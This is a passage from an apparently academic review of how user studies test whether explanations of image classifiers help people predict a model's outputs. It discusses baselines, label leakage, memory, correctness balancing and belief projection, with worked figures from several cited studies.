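Their reason for repeating the items is still good. Everyone working with a dataset sees the same data, and the second round cannot be easier or harder than the first because its items are identical. When the items differ between rounds, a change over time is hard to interpret. The baseline group in the husky-and-wolf test gained ten points between the first two sessions, and nobody can tell how much of the gain came from learning and how much from an easier set of photographs.

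The fixed order probably did limited damage. Practice should affect all five methods about equally, and the average change across them was only 1.7 points on film reviews and 4.7 on income records, so practice can't have added much unless the explanations were harmful enough to cancel it out. The fixed order matters more for LIME's success on income records. LIME gained about 11 points there, but the other four methods gained an average of 3.1, so its advantage over them is about 8 points. With intervals this wide, that could easily be chance.

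Hase and Bansal checked for a related problem, regression to the mean. A group that does badly in the first round through bad luck will tend to improve in the second, whatever happens in between. But the largest gains came from groups whose first-round accuracy was above average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it.

Colin and colleagues avoid practice effects by giving each person only one condition. But one group may happen to contain more able people, so this design requires bigger groups. Another solution is to keep the two rounds and add a group that studies the unexplained examples both times. Subtracting this group's improvement from the other group's would remove the effect of practice while keeping the items matched.

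Colin and colleagues also left out the true labels that Hase and Bansal showed. True labels let people see where the model goes wrong, which nobody could work out from an income record alone. But participants have to predict the model's output, and the labels may distract them from it.

### Simple baselines that are hard to beat

A comparison group can do very well if researchers choose its examples carefully. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested feature visualization, a popular way of explaining what a unit in a network responds to. The method starts from an image, typically noise, and adjusts the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. This produces synthetic pictures full of textures and fragments of objects. Their baseline was ordinary photographs that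 activate the unit strongly.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. On each trial they saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the reference images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered correctly almost four seconds faster. Without reference images, they scored close to 50%. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 91% correct for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. People with experience of neural networks did no better than the others.

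The photographs are much like what a no-explanation baseline group sees, since they are inputs paired with information about the network's response. With the photographs as the baseline, the Utility formula divides the 82% accuracy for synthetic images by the 92% for photographs, giving synthetic images a score of 0.89. With the roughly 50% that people scored without references as the baseline, the score is about 1.6. The same explanation therefore looks harmful or very useful depending on what the comparison group saw.

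Borowski and colleagues considered whether photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were also photographs with extreme activations. They replied that explaining a unit is meant to show how it behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but people may still have simply picked the test photograph that looked most like the references.

Zimmermann and colleagues' follow-up experiment with covered patches made this harder by taking both options from the same photograph. Each of its five groups had 50 online participants. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with photographs and other visualisations. Photographs no longer did better than synthetic images, but the two were about equal, even though supporters of synthetic images say they isolate what *causes* a unit to respond. All the visualisations beat the 60% that people scored without them, but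 they were only about four points ahead of the rule about leaving the main object uncovered.

These participants predicted the activity of single units rather than a classifier's final output. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) studied a whole classifier in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*. They made a program, Two4Two, that draws two kinds of abstract animal out of blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. The researchers also gave the classifier other clues. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. When it was clear, Peekies usually had squarer blocks and Stretchies rounder ones. The background colour was unrelated to the class.

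The baseline group saw a grid of 50 images in five columns, ranging from those classified as Peeky with high confidence to those classified as Stretchy with high confidence. Another group saw counterfactuals, in which an image changes gradually as the classifier's output moves from one class to the other. The last group saw concept explanations, sets of images with highlighted regions that the network represents similarly. Everyone then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system, so guessing would score 50%.

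Before the main study, Sixt and colleagues tested the grid alone to make sure there was room for improvement. Only 49% of participants recognised that colour mattered. They then recruited 240 people for the main study and analysed 192:

| Correct answers about | Grid of images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
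| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The grid scored clearly higher than the concept explanations, and its overall score did not differ significantly from that of the counterfactuals. The concept explanations did worse than guessing on every attribute. Some participants expected only the relevant feature to be highlighted, and when the whole animal was highlighted, they could not tell whether its colour or shape was responsible.

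Counterfactuals were significantly better than the grid for legs and colour but worse for the background. The altered images had slightly different backgrounds, and 12 of the 21 people who noticed this decided that the background mattered. Their conclusion had some basis, because when Sixt and colleagues changed only the background, the classifier's answer flipped in 2.6% of cases, compared with 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. Unlike the background, though, shape pushed the output in a fairly consistent direction.

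The researchers removed people whose written answers showed that they had seriously misunderstood the task. They removed 9 of the 80 people in the grid group, 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group. Since they removed more confused people from the groups with explanations, the comparison, if anything, favored the explanations.

Sixt and colleagues asked about relevance partly because they considered forward prediction very hard for lay people. The two tasks could give different results, because someone can know that colour matters to the classifier without knowing which colour goes with Stretchy. Knowing only that colour matters would not help them predict the classifier's answer for a red animal.

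## Should the explanation be visible while people predict?

Researchers can show each test image with its own explanation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed, or show the image alone. Showing the explanation is a problem because attribution methods usually compute a map from the classifier's output, which is what participants have to predict.

An explanation can give away the classifier's output without teaching people how the classifier works, a problem called label leakage. Colin and colleagues illustrate it with a thought experiment in which an attribution method's maps encode only the predicted class, for instance by turning the whole image red for "wolf" and blue for "husky". Anyone who noticed the code would predict every output correctly while the maps were visible, so the method would get a perfect score. But that person wouldn't know that the classifier relies on snow, and would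 be no better than before at predicting its output for a photograph without a map.

### How real explanations leak

Some explanations openly leak the model's output. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME comes with a predicted probability, which nearly always indicates the output. Removing the probability would not prevent this, because participants also see the weights and could add them up. Leaks can also develop during training. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes systems in which one model learns to write explanations and another learns to predict from them. The two can end up using a trivial code, such as a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones.

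A heatmap's shape or position can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows how this happens in automatic tests that blank out some pixels, retrain a classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If objects of one class tend to be on the left and objects of another on the right, the blanked-out area will tend to be on the same side as the object. The retrained classifier can then identify the class from the position of the blank area alone. A person who sees heatmaps during a test could also learn to identify the class from their position.

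One response is to leave the explanation visible and correct the score. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) does this for written explanations, using a language model in place of the person. If the language model can predict the output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The method then calculates how much the explanations improve accuracy within each group and averages the two gains:

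$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is accuracy with the input and the explanation minus accuracy with the input alone. The equal weights stop the larger group from dominating, which matters because even explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. In the paper, leaking is not a fault in itself.

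*Evaluating Explanations* objects that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other ten raise it from 60% to 62%. The plain average gain is about 36 points and the adjusted gain is 21. The adjustment reduces the credit for leaking but doesn't remove it, since the explanations that don't leak improve accuracy by only two points. If every explanation leaks, as in the thought experiment, the second group is empty and the formula has no second gain to average with the first.

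Hiding explanations during the test is simpler, which is why Poché and colleagues do it in *ConSim*, but it does not stop every leak. Researchers sometimes replace class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that a predictor cannot succeed just by classifying the input correctly. In their 2026 follow-up, Poché and colleagues found that explanations seen only during study can reveal what these labels stand for. For example, if an explanation links Class_0 with the concept "surgeon", the predictor can classify new texts from its own knowledge. Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline whose explanations only name the class, because a method that cannot beat this baseline may get its score from revealing the names. Heatmaps contain no words, but they could still reveal which object "Class_0" refers to if each photograph shows several objects.

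### Three tasks with one name

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, give a formal statement of forward simulation. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\hat{y} = f(x), \qquad e = g(x, \hat{y}, f), \qquad \check{y} = u(x, e)$$

The model $f$ turns the input $x$ into an output $\hat{y}$. The explanation method $g$ produces an explanation $e$, and the user $u$ makes a prediction $\check{y}$, which should match $\hat{y}$. Leakage is possible because $\hat{y}$ is one of the ingredients of $e$. Rawshan and colleagues say that the user works from the input's attributes "and/or the explanation", and this wording is loose enough to cover quite different tasks:

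| What the participant sees at test | What a high score can show |
|---|---|
| A new image alone, after studying other images with explanations | The participant knows something about the classifier that carries over to new images |
| A new image with its own explanation | The participant can work out the output with the explanation's help, or read it off the explanation |
| Only the part of an image that the explanation highlights | The visible part is enough for a person to recognise the object |

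The last task differs most from the others. One example is the user study in *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026). MorphoSHAP is an attribution method that credits whole shapes in an image, such as a circle or a long thin region, instead of separate pixels. The researchers showed 43 people heatmaps from four methods, each next to a copy of the image showing only the highlighted region. They asked "What is this object?" and offered four classes and "Not sure".

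Participants were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other methods that divide the image into regions. Each method revealed the same area of the image, so none had the advantage of showing more. Prabhakaran and colleagues call the task forward simulation, but they scored answers against the class of the object in the image, not the classifier's output. If the classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf, a participant who predicted "wolf" would have been marked wrong.

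This scoring can rank an inaccurate map above an accurate one. An accurate map of the husky-and-wolf classifier would reveal the snow and hide the dog, so people couldn't identify the dog. A program that outlined the main object in every photograph would score very well without using the classifier. Outlines may also give MorphoSHAP an advantage, since a bird-shaped cut-out suggests a bird even if the pixels inside it are hard to make out.

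Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class, but Grad-CAM had the highest score, and their statistical test shows only that the four methods did not all score the same. They also say that MorphoSHAP demanded the least mental effort, citing its median decision time of 6.78 seconds, the shortest of the four, but the differences in time were not significant. Participants did clearly prefer MorphoSHAP, choosing its heatmap as the best in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%.

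Biessmann and Refiano's experiment with partly hidden faces was of the same kind. Such tests can help determine whether highlighted regions are recognisable, but they can't show whether people understand a classifier.

### Guessing a classifier's mistakes with the maps in view

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used the second task, with the whole image and its explanations on screen. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk photographs that an image classifier had labelled wrongly. The workers saw the correct label, learned that an algorithm had "misidentified this image as something else", and had to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four options were random labels from the classifier's list of 1,000, so guessing would score 20%.

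Workers in the explanation condition saw five maps at once: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from ExtremalPerturb, which searches for a small region that is enough to keep the classifier's output stable. The ExtremalPerturb maps preserved 20%, 40% and 50% of the image and blacked out the rest. A short text explained each kind of map.

In the first experiment, each condition had its own 100 images, and nine workers judged each image. Accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them. The comparison was imperfect because the images differed and 36 of the 45 workers took part in both conditions. The second experiment fixed both problems by using the same 200 new images in both conditions and different workers in each, 63 without maps and 42 with them. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them. The difference was statistically significant in both experiments.

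Shen and Huang also sorted the classifier's mistakes into five types:

| Type of mistake | Exp. 1, no maps | Exp. 1, maps | Exp. 2, no maps | Exp. 2, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by only part of the object | 76% | 77% | 52% | 57% |
| Labelling a different object in the picture | 77% | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| Confusing classes that look alike | 87% | **71%** | 84% | **66%** |
| Relying on the background or scene | 75% | **54%** | 59% | **41%** |
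| No real mistake (the dataset's label may be wrong) | 78% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| All images | 81% | **73%** | 73% | **63%** |

The figures in bold are significantly lower than those without maps. The small gains in the first two rows are not significant. In the first experiment, the two sets of images contained different mixes of mistakes, but this does not explain the result. With the same mix in both sets, the gap would still have been 6 to 10 points, depending on the mix.

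In the second experiment, the classifier confused similar classes in 112 of the 200 images, and these images account for nearly all of the net loss. These mistakes were also the easiest to guess without maps. Workers only had to pick which of five labels, four of them random, looked most like the object in the photograph. They could do this by knowing what things look like, with hardly any knowledge of the classifier. The maps may have drawn their attention away from the object's overall appearance, which was their best clue.

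Shen and Huang suggest other reasons for the failure. The maps may not be accurate enough, they may work badly on images that the classifier gets wrong, or heatmaps may be a poor way to convey the information. They also acknowledge that showing five maps together could have made each less effective, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad would do alone.

These results show that a visible explanation does not always inflate scores. If the maps revealed the answers, most workers did not notice. The maps could most easily reveal the answer in pictures with several objects, where a map centred on the car suggests that the classifier answered "car". Accuracy on those images rose by six points in one experiment and three in the other, which could be chance. Even a real gain might not count as leakage, since heatmaps are partly meant to show which object the classifier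 responded to.

The task had no study phase, so it tested whether maps help people interpret one mistake at a time, not whether people can learn a rule from several maps. This may be why the maps did harm when the classifier had relied on the background, while Grad-CAM maps helped a great deal in the husky-and-wolf test. The classifier relied on the background in that test too, but people could compare maps across several photographs whose outputs they already knew. Colin and colleagues say their null result with foxes agrees with Shen and Huang's finding. Both studies found that maps didn't help people predict mistakes on ordinary photographs, but Colin and colleagues tested what people had learned, while Shen and Huang tested what people could work out on the spot.

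### The case for leaving the explanation in view

The best argument for showing explanations during the test is that people can see them when they use them in practice. A radiologist looks at a heatmap alongside the X-ray it explains, and has no reason to memorise other patients' heatmaps. But the radiologist also sees the classifier's output, which a prediction test has to hide. Baer and colleagues distinguish forward simulation from studies of joint decision-making, where people see both the output and the explanation, and researchers measure how much people rely on the AI or how well people and the AI perform together. Those studies are closer to real use than either version of the prediction task.

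Some explanations may also be useful only when people can look at them next to an input. Hase and Bansal suggest this because their Prototype method helped in counterfactual tests but not in forward ones. In the counterfactual tests, the explanation of the original input stayed on screen during prediction. Showing it largely avoids leakage, because participants were predicting the output for an edited input. Hase and Bansal also chose edits that left the output unchanged half the time, so knowing the original output did not help.

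Baer and colleagues showed participants the explanation of the test item while they predicted, but kept it from giving away the answer. Participants saw a wavy line with a highlighted stretch and predicted whether a simulated AI would answer "Class A" or "Class B". A peak in the relevant stretch meant Class A, and a dip meant Class B. The researchers placed this stretch at random, independently of the class, so participants could not infer the answer from its position. Even with a fully correct explanation, participants had to look at the line under the highlighting and know what a peak or a dip meant.

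The relevant stretch was hard to find by eye, so without the highlighting, even someone who knew the rule would not have known where to apply it. Hiding the explanation is fair only if people can find the relevant part of a new image themselves, which is easier when that part is snow in a photograph than when it is a few particular veins on a leaf.

The safeguard doesn't guarantee understanding, since about half of the most accurate participants who saw fully correct explanations could not describe the rule. It is also hard to apply to a real classifier, because the researchers cannot choose which areas the map highlights. They could instead test for leakage by showing some people the maps without the photographs. If these people predict the outputs better than chance, the maps' shape or position contains information about the outputs.

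Baer and colleagues describe the experiments by Colin and colleagues as close to their own, but the two studies measure different abilities. Baer and colleagues tested whether people can use a map while looking at it. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, participants saw no maps at test, so the maps could help only through what people had learned from them earlier.

### How much does memory matter?

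Hiding the explanation means participants have to remember what they learned from it. Hase and Bansal's participants could not look back at the examples, and some said they had trouble retaining their insights. An explanation that taught people something useful could therefore have looked useless because they forgot what they had learned a few minutes later.

Rawshan and colleagues measured the effect of taking an explanation away. Their 340 online participants predicted how an AI would classify mushrooms or wines from six attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content. Some saw a decision tree (a set of branching rules), some a list of weights to multiply by the attributes, and others a mixture. The tree or list was the same for every mushroom or wine and did not show the AI's answer. Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some without, and learned the AI's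 answer after each one.

| Accuracy with rules | Explanation visible | Explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wines | 74.8% | 63.9% |

When the rules were hidden, people scored 15 points lower on mushrooms and 11 points lower on wines. In a smaller, earlier think-aloud study, one participant said they had compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, and Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to absorb. That seems plausible for wines, where people scored 72.3% with the weights hidden. But on mushrooms they scored only 65.6% even when they could see the weights, so they may have had little useful knowledge to forget.

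Heatmaps probably make different demands on memory than decision trees do. A decision tree states its rules, and the participant has to remember the thresholds. With heatmaps, the participant has to infer a rule by comparing pictures. A rule such as "snow means wolf" is easy to remember once found, so participants are more likely to have trouble because they forget earlier pictures while still looking for the rule.

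In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, a reservoir keeps the latest of those example pictures in view. It doesn't show an explanation of the test image, so it doesn't cause the leak that hiding the explanation was meant to prevent. Participants could answer by finding the most similar example instead of learning a rule, but so could the baseline group. Every group had a reservoir, so we don't know how much it helped.

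An experiment could settle this by giving all participants maps to study, then testing one group without the reservoir, one with it, and one with both the reservoir and a map on each test image. The difference between the first two groups would show how much people forget. If the third group did better than the second, the extra accuracy would have to come from the test maps, either because they leak the classifier's answer or because they help people see where to apply what they have learned.

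## Which images should people study and be tested on?

If a classifier labels 90% of photographs correctly, anyone who ignores it and correctly names the object in each photograph will predict about 90% of its outputs. Explanations can then raise the score by only about ten points. Less accurate models cause the same problem. The models that Hase and Bansal explained classified about 81% of film reviews and 83% of income records correctly, so on a random sample of reviews, a participant who judged every review correctly would have scored about 81% without learning anything about the model.

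### Making the classifier wrong half the time

The usual remedy is correctness balancing, which means choosing images so that the classifier is right on a fixed share of them, normally half. With an even split, someone who always predicts that the classifier will name the object correctly scores 50%.

Even when a test has equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, a participant can score well by repeating one answer. Suppose it contains ten huskies and ten wolves, all of which the classifier labels "husky". The classifier is right on half of them, but a participant who answers "husky" every time scores 100%. Hase and Bansal prevented this by including equal numbers of all four combinations of true class and output, so that neither naming the true class nor repeating one answer could beat guessing. They also checked beforehand that participants understood the balance.

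Colin and colleagues balanced two of their three image sets so that the classifier was right on half the images and wrong on the other half. One set showed huskies and wolves. An earlier study had found that explanations exposed this kind of classifier's reliance on the background, so Colin and colleagues used the same type of network and similar photographs to check their own method. The other set showed kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the classifier was a standard network already trained on that collection. They chose these two classes because the network mixed them up often enough to supply the errors they needed.

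With the leaves, they did not explicitly try to control for what people already knew, because they did not expect online workers to know botany. Shape does not separate the two plant families (Betulaceae and Celastraceae), so participants would have to rely on details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.

Baer and colleagues go further with unfamiliar material. They used artificial line graphs because, they argue, people's visual intuition can make up for a poor explanation in image tasks. The block animals of Sixt and colleagues also gave people little prior knowledge to use. With such material, researchers don't have to search for errors, but they can't find out whether an explanation can overcome a person's mistaken assumptions about a classifier. That is much of what an explanation has to do when the pictures show familiar animals such as dogs or foxes.

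Balancing can also make heatmaps less useful, because two classes that a good classifier often confuses tend to look alike. People learn little from a heatmap that highlights the ears of both kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped with the huskies and the leaves but not with the foxes. The three sets differ in how familiar the classes are, how alike they look and what the classifier relies on, so we can't attribute the mixed results to any one of these.

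### People expect the classifier to agree with them

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, measured belief projection, people's tendency to assume that a classifier will answer as they would. On each of 150 trials, participants saw a photograph and chose which of two labels "the robot" had given it. The robot was an ImageNet classifier that had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. Participants knew it sometimes made mistakes but received no feedback.

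The researchers compared people's answers with those of three imaginary participants. One guesses, and is right half the time on every kind of image. Another understands the classifier perfectly and is always right. The last recognises every object and assumes that the classifier does too. This person predicts all of the correct outputs and none of the errors, which gives 33% overall. Real participants without explanations were closest to the last one:

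| Share of outputs predicted | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 49.83% | 55.04% |
| Images the classifier got right (sensitivity) | 85.26% | 78.90% |
| Images the classifier got wrong (specificity) | 32.54% | 43.98% |

The more familiar the two categories were, the better people predicted the classifier's correct outputs and the worse they predicted its errors. A study that uses barns and flagpoles will therefore show more belief projection than one that uses two obscure breeds of terrier.

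The full explanation combined heatmaps with four example images, two from each category. The examples were chosen by Bayesian Teaching, a method that uses a second model as a stand-in for the participant and selects examples that would lead this stand-in to the classifier's answer. Across all groups in the experiment, heatmaps improved predictions of errors and worsened predictions of correct outputs. Well-chosen examples led to better predictions of correct outputs than a deliberately mixed selection did, but not to significantly better predictions of errors.

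Participants could see all of these explanations while predicting, and the method had used the classifier's answer to choose the examples. A participant could therefore have predicted more accurately by picking the category whose examples looked most like the photograph, without learning anything about the classifier.

Much of the gain in overall accuracy also comes from the mix of images. Since two-thirds of the outputs were errors, someone who always chose the label that did *not* fit the photograph would have scored 67%, better than either group. Explanations moved people toward that strategy, as they chose the true label less often both when the classifier was wrong (56% of the time, down from 67%) and when it was right (79%, down from 85%). People became more suspicious of the classifier in general, but only slightly better at telling when it was wrong. Their ability to tell the two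 situations apart, measured by $d'$ calculated from the group averages, was about 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, by three of the same researchers, puts belief projection into a formula. Let $x$ be the image, $e$ the heatmap and $c$ a possible label. After seeing the map, a person's belief that the classifier chose $c$ is

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

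$P(c \mid x)$ is the person's belief before seeing the map, which the researchers estimated from a group that saw no explanations. $p(e \mid c, x)$ is the probability that the person would have given this map as the reason for label $c$. To estimate it, the researchers asked other people to outline the regions that mattered for each label, then compared the outlines with the map. The formula's predictions for each image had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers.

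If people would outline the same regions for both labels, $p(e \mid c, x)$ is the same for both and cancels out, so the map doesn't change their belief. The two foxes are probably an example, since most people would presumably outline the face and ears for either label. The formula describes maps that people see while predicting, but a map that fits both labels equally well is unlikely to teach them much during study either.

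### How the mix of images can reverse a result

Few classifiers in use are wrong about half or two-thirds of their images. Yang and colleagues do not work out what their results would mean for a more accurate one, but the calculation is short. If $a$ is the share of images that the classifier gets right, then

$$\text{overall agreement} = a \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - a) \times \text{specificity}$$

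Explanations cost participants 6.36 points of sensitivity and gained them 11.44 points of specificity. The loss and the gain cancel out when

$$a = \frac{11.44}{11.44 + 6.36} \approx 0.64$$

With these rates, explanations improve overall agreement only if the classifier is right less than about 64% of the time:

| Share of images the classifier gets right | Agreement without explanations | Agreement with explanations | Difference |
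|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (the mix in the experiment) | 50.1% | 55.6% | +5.5 points |
| 50% (a balanced test) | 58.9% | 61.4% | +2.5 |
| 64% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 74.7% | 71.9% | −2.8 |
| 95% | 82.6% | 77.2% | −5.5 |

The first row differs from the published overall figures by 0.3 and 0.6 points, perhaps because of how the researchers averaged. A balanced test would favour the explanations, but a test on the ordinary outputs of a classifier with 80% accuracy would count against them. For the classifier Yang and colleagues used, a test on ordinary outputs might also favour the explanations, because a version trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories was right 52.86% of the time, which is below the crossover.

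The crossover is also imprecise. Raising only the explained group's sensitivity from the bottom of its 95% interval (71.59%) to the top (84.80%) moves the crossover from 46% to 96%.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of images changes, but they may not. People who use an accurate classifier and see its results will learn that it is usually right, and will probably expect fewer errors. The classifier's errors in use may also differ from its errors on the study images. Yang and colleagues took half of their candidate categories from those the classifier did best or worst on, and the other half from those most easily confused with them, so their images are not a representative sample of the images the classifier would be given in use.

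Overall agreement might be the wrong goal. Out of 1,000 images from a classifier that is right 95% of the time, explanations would help people anticipate about six more errors, but would also make them wrongly doubt about 60 more correct outputs. That is worthwhile only if an unnoticed error does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless doubt, as it might in a hospital.

Müller's review suggests that this pattern is common. When the task was to judge or predict the AI, maps tended to help on images the AI got wrong, and the studies that found this saw no benefit, or even harm, on images it got right. The foxes were among the exceptions. A method can also help people with the classifier's errors without hurting them on its correct classifications. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared two ways of choosing similar examples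 to explain a classification. With the new method, people rated wrong classifications as less correct on average (2.49, against 2.83 with the standard method) and rated correct ones about the same (4.33 and 4.35). If predictions followed the same pattern, the new method would do better overall with almost any realistic mix of correct and wrong classifications, though its advantage would shrink as the classifier improved.

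Balanced tests are still worth running, because a random sample of an accurate classifier's outputs contains too few errors to learn much from. But researchers should report participants' accuracy separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs, so that readers can reweight the results for the classifier they have in mind.

### Choosing images by the type of outcome

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) chose both study and test images by the classifier's results on them. The classifier could detect several kinds of object in one photograph. The 64 participants, all with technical backgrounds, predicted whether it would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. For each animal, the classifier had made a correct detection in three photographs, missed the animal in two, and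 reported it in two where there was none.

Participants saw each test photograph alongside 12 examples, which the researchers chose for their similarity to it, as measured inside the network. Six were correct detections, three were misses and three were false alarms. Half of the participants saw heatmaps on the examples, but nobody saw a heatmap on the test photograph. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the output back through the network to the pixels.

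People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs and people without them 55.1%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Showing the classifier's scores for each example made no significant difference. Maps had a clearer effect on what people thought mattered. Features that a map can pinpoint, such as parts of the animal, made up 84% of the features participants named with maps and 55% without them. The rest were general properties such as background or lighting. A classifier may well depend on those too, so maps could draw attention away from something important.

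Alqaraawi and colleagues included no photographs in which the classifier correctly reported that there was no cat or horse. The classifier therefore reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test photographs, and a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, well above the group shown maps. Participants could have picked up this strategy from the examples, since the classifier had reported the animal in nine of every 12. Including the missing type of photograph would have allowed a balance of "yes" and "no" answers.

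The paper also gives enough figures to work out roughly where the maps helped, provided that the error rates in its conclusion describe the group with maps. They do seem to, because they reproduce the published averages:

| Type of test photograph | Number | Accuracy with maps | Accuracy without maps (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 6 | about 80% | about 79% |
| False alarm | 4 | 49.2% | about 45% |
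| Miss | 4 | 43.8% | about 30% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from images the classifier got wrong, especially the misses. Unlike Yang and colleagues' explanations, these maps did not make people's predictions worse when the classifier was right, so a set with more correct outputs would shrink the benefit but not reverse it. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the gain would be little more than one point. This estimate is rough at best because each error figure rests on only four photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about separate outcome types.

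Participants showed belief projection here too. They expected the classifier to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9%.

### Typical, extreme and hand-picked images

Alqaraawi and colleagues drew their test photographs at random from those with middling classifier scores. In pilot studies, people found the classifier's output easy to predict for high-scoring photographs and almost impossible to predict for those near the cut-off. Excluding both kinds is a sensible way to make a test more sensitive, because images that everyone or no one gets right don't help distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. The 60.7% figure is therefore an estimate for middling cases, not for the classifier's outputs in general.

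Extreme study images make a pattern obvious, and the most extreme are the synthetic pictures that feature visualization produces. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks process such pictures largely along different paths from natural images. The researchers also built a network in which one unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic picture shows a doughnut. An ordinary network would not be expected to be rigged this way, but the demonstration shows that an image can excite a unit strongly and still mislead people about what the unit does with photographs.

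Random selection avoids these problems, but it can leave too few images of each class for people to learn from. Prabhakaran and colleagues picked 150 ImageNet classes at random and one random image from each. That suits a study in which people judge heatmaps one at a time, but it would not work if people had to study examples and then predict the classifier's output, because they can't learn how a classifier treats huskies from one image of a husky.

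The most serious bias arises when researchers choose images on which the explanation looks clear. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw five images that three classifiers had labelled identically, and used the explanations to pick the most accurate classifier. For each explanation method, the researchers had selected images on which the more accurate classifiers produced more reasonable explanations. This selection ensures that the task has an answer people can find, and the study may be a fair test of whether they can read an explanation. But it cannot show that explanations reveal which classifier is better, because the researchers excluded images on which the more accurate classifiers didn't produce more reasonable explanations.

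Alqaraawi and colleagues used six correct detections but only three misses and three false alarms as their 12 examples, because maps of correct detections were more informative. Maps of misses usually highlighted very little, but a user who wants to know why a classifier missed a cat has to rely on those maps. It is fairer to set the rules for choosing images before computing any heatmaps, and to keep the images whose maps turn out to be confusing.

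### Test images that resemble the study images

A classifier will usually give the same output for photographs of the same dog taken seconds apart. If one is in the study set and another is in the test, a participant can copy the answer without finding any rule. In the extreme case, the test reuses a study image. Colin and colleagues did this in their catch trials, which they expected every attentive participant to get right.

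Test images that nearly duplicate study images raise everyone's accuracy, which leaves less room for a difference between groups. They don't automatically favour explanations, because they help the baseline group as much as anyone. Removing all similar images would go too far, though, since people need some resemblance to apply what they have learned. One compromise is to calculate how accurate a participant would be if they always copied the classifier's output for the most similar study image. If that accuracy is far above chance, the test probably needs different images.

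Whether the classifier was trained on the images also matters. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested people on photographs held out from training, whereas Yang and colleagues sampled theirs from the training set. Classifiers generally make fewer mistakes on images they were trained on, and the remaining mistakes may be unusual, such as those on mislabeled photographs. Held-out images are safer if the aim is to predict how a classifier will behave in use.

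### Two classes or many?

Most of these experiments use two classes because people can learn only a limited amount in a few minutes. Participants in the pilot studies by Alqaraawi and colleagues were very confused when the class kept changing, and they learned little about any one class. The main study therefore used only cats and horses, and showed all the photographs for one animal before starting on the other.

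Yang and colleagues instead used 83 categories. Their results cover a much wider range of the classifier's behaviour than a finding about huskies and wolves, which may not apply to any other pair of classes. But their participants had little chance to learn a rule, because they saw a new pair of labels on most trials and received no feedback.

Offering two labels also makes errors much easier to predict than they would be in practice. When the classifier was wrong, participants in Yang and colleagues' study chose between the true label and the classifier's wrong one. Someone using a classifier with 1,000 classes would have to think of the wrong label unaided. With explanations, people predicted 43.98% of errors, but this figure measures how often they suspected a mistake when they were shown the wrong label. They would surely have named far fewer of those labels on their own.

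## How are participants, conditions and images assigned and counterbalanced?

After choosing the images, researchers must decide who will see which ones, in what order and with what explanations. If the people who get heatmaps are more careful than the baseline group, or take an easier test, the heatmaps will seem to help even if they are useless.

### One condition per person, or several?

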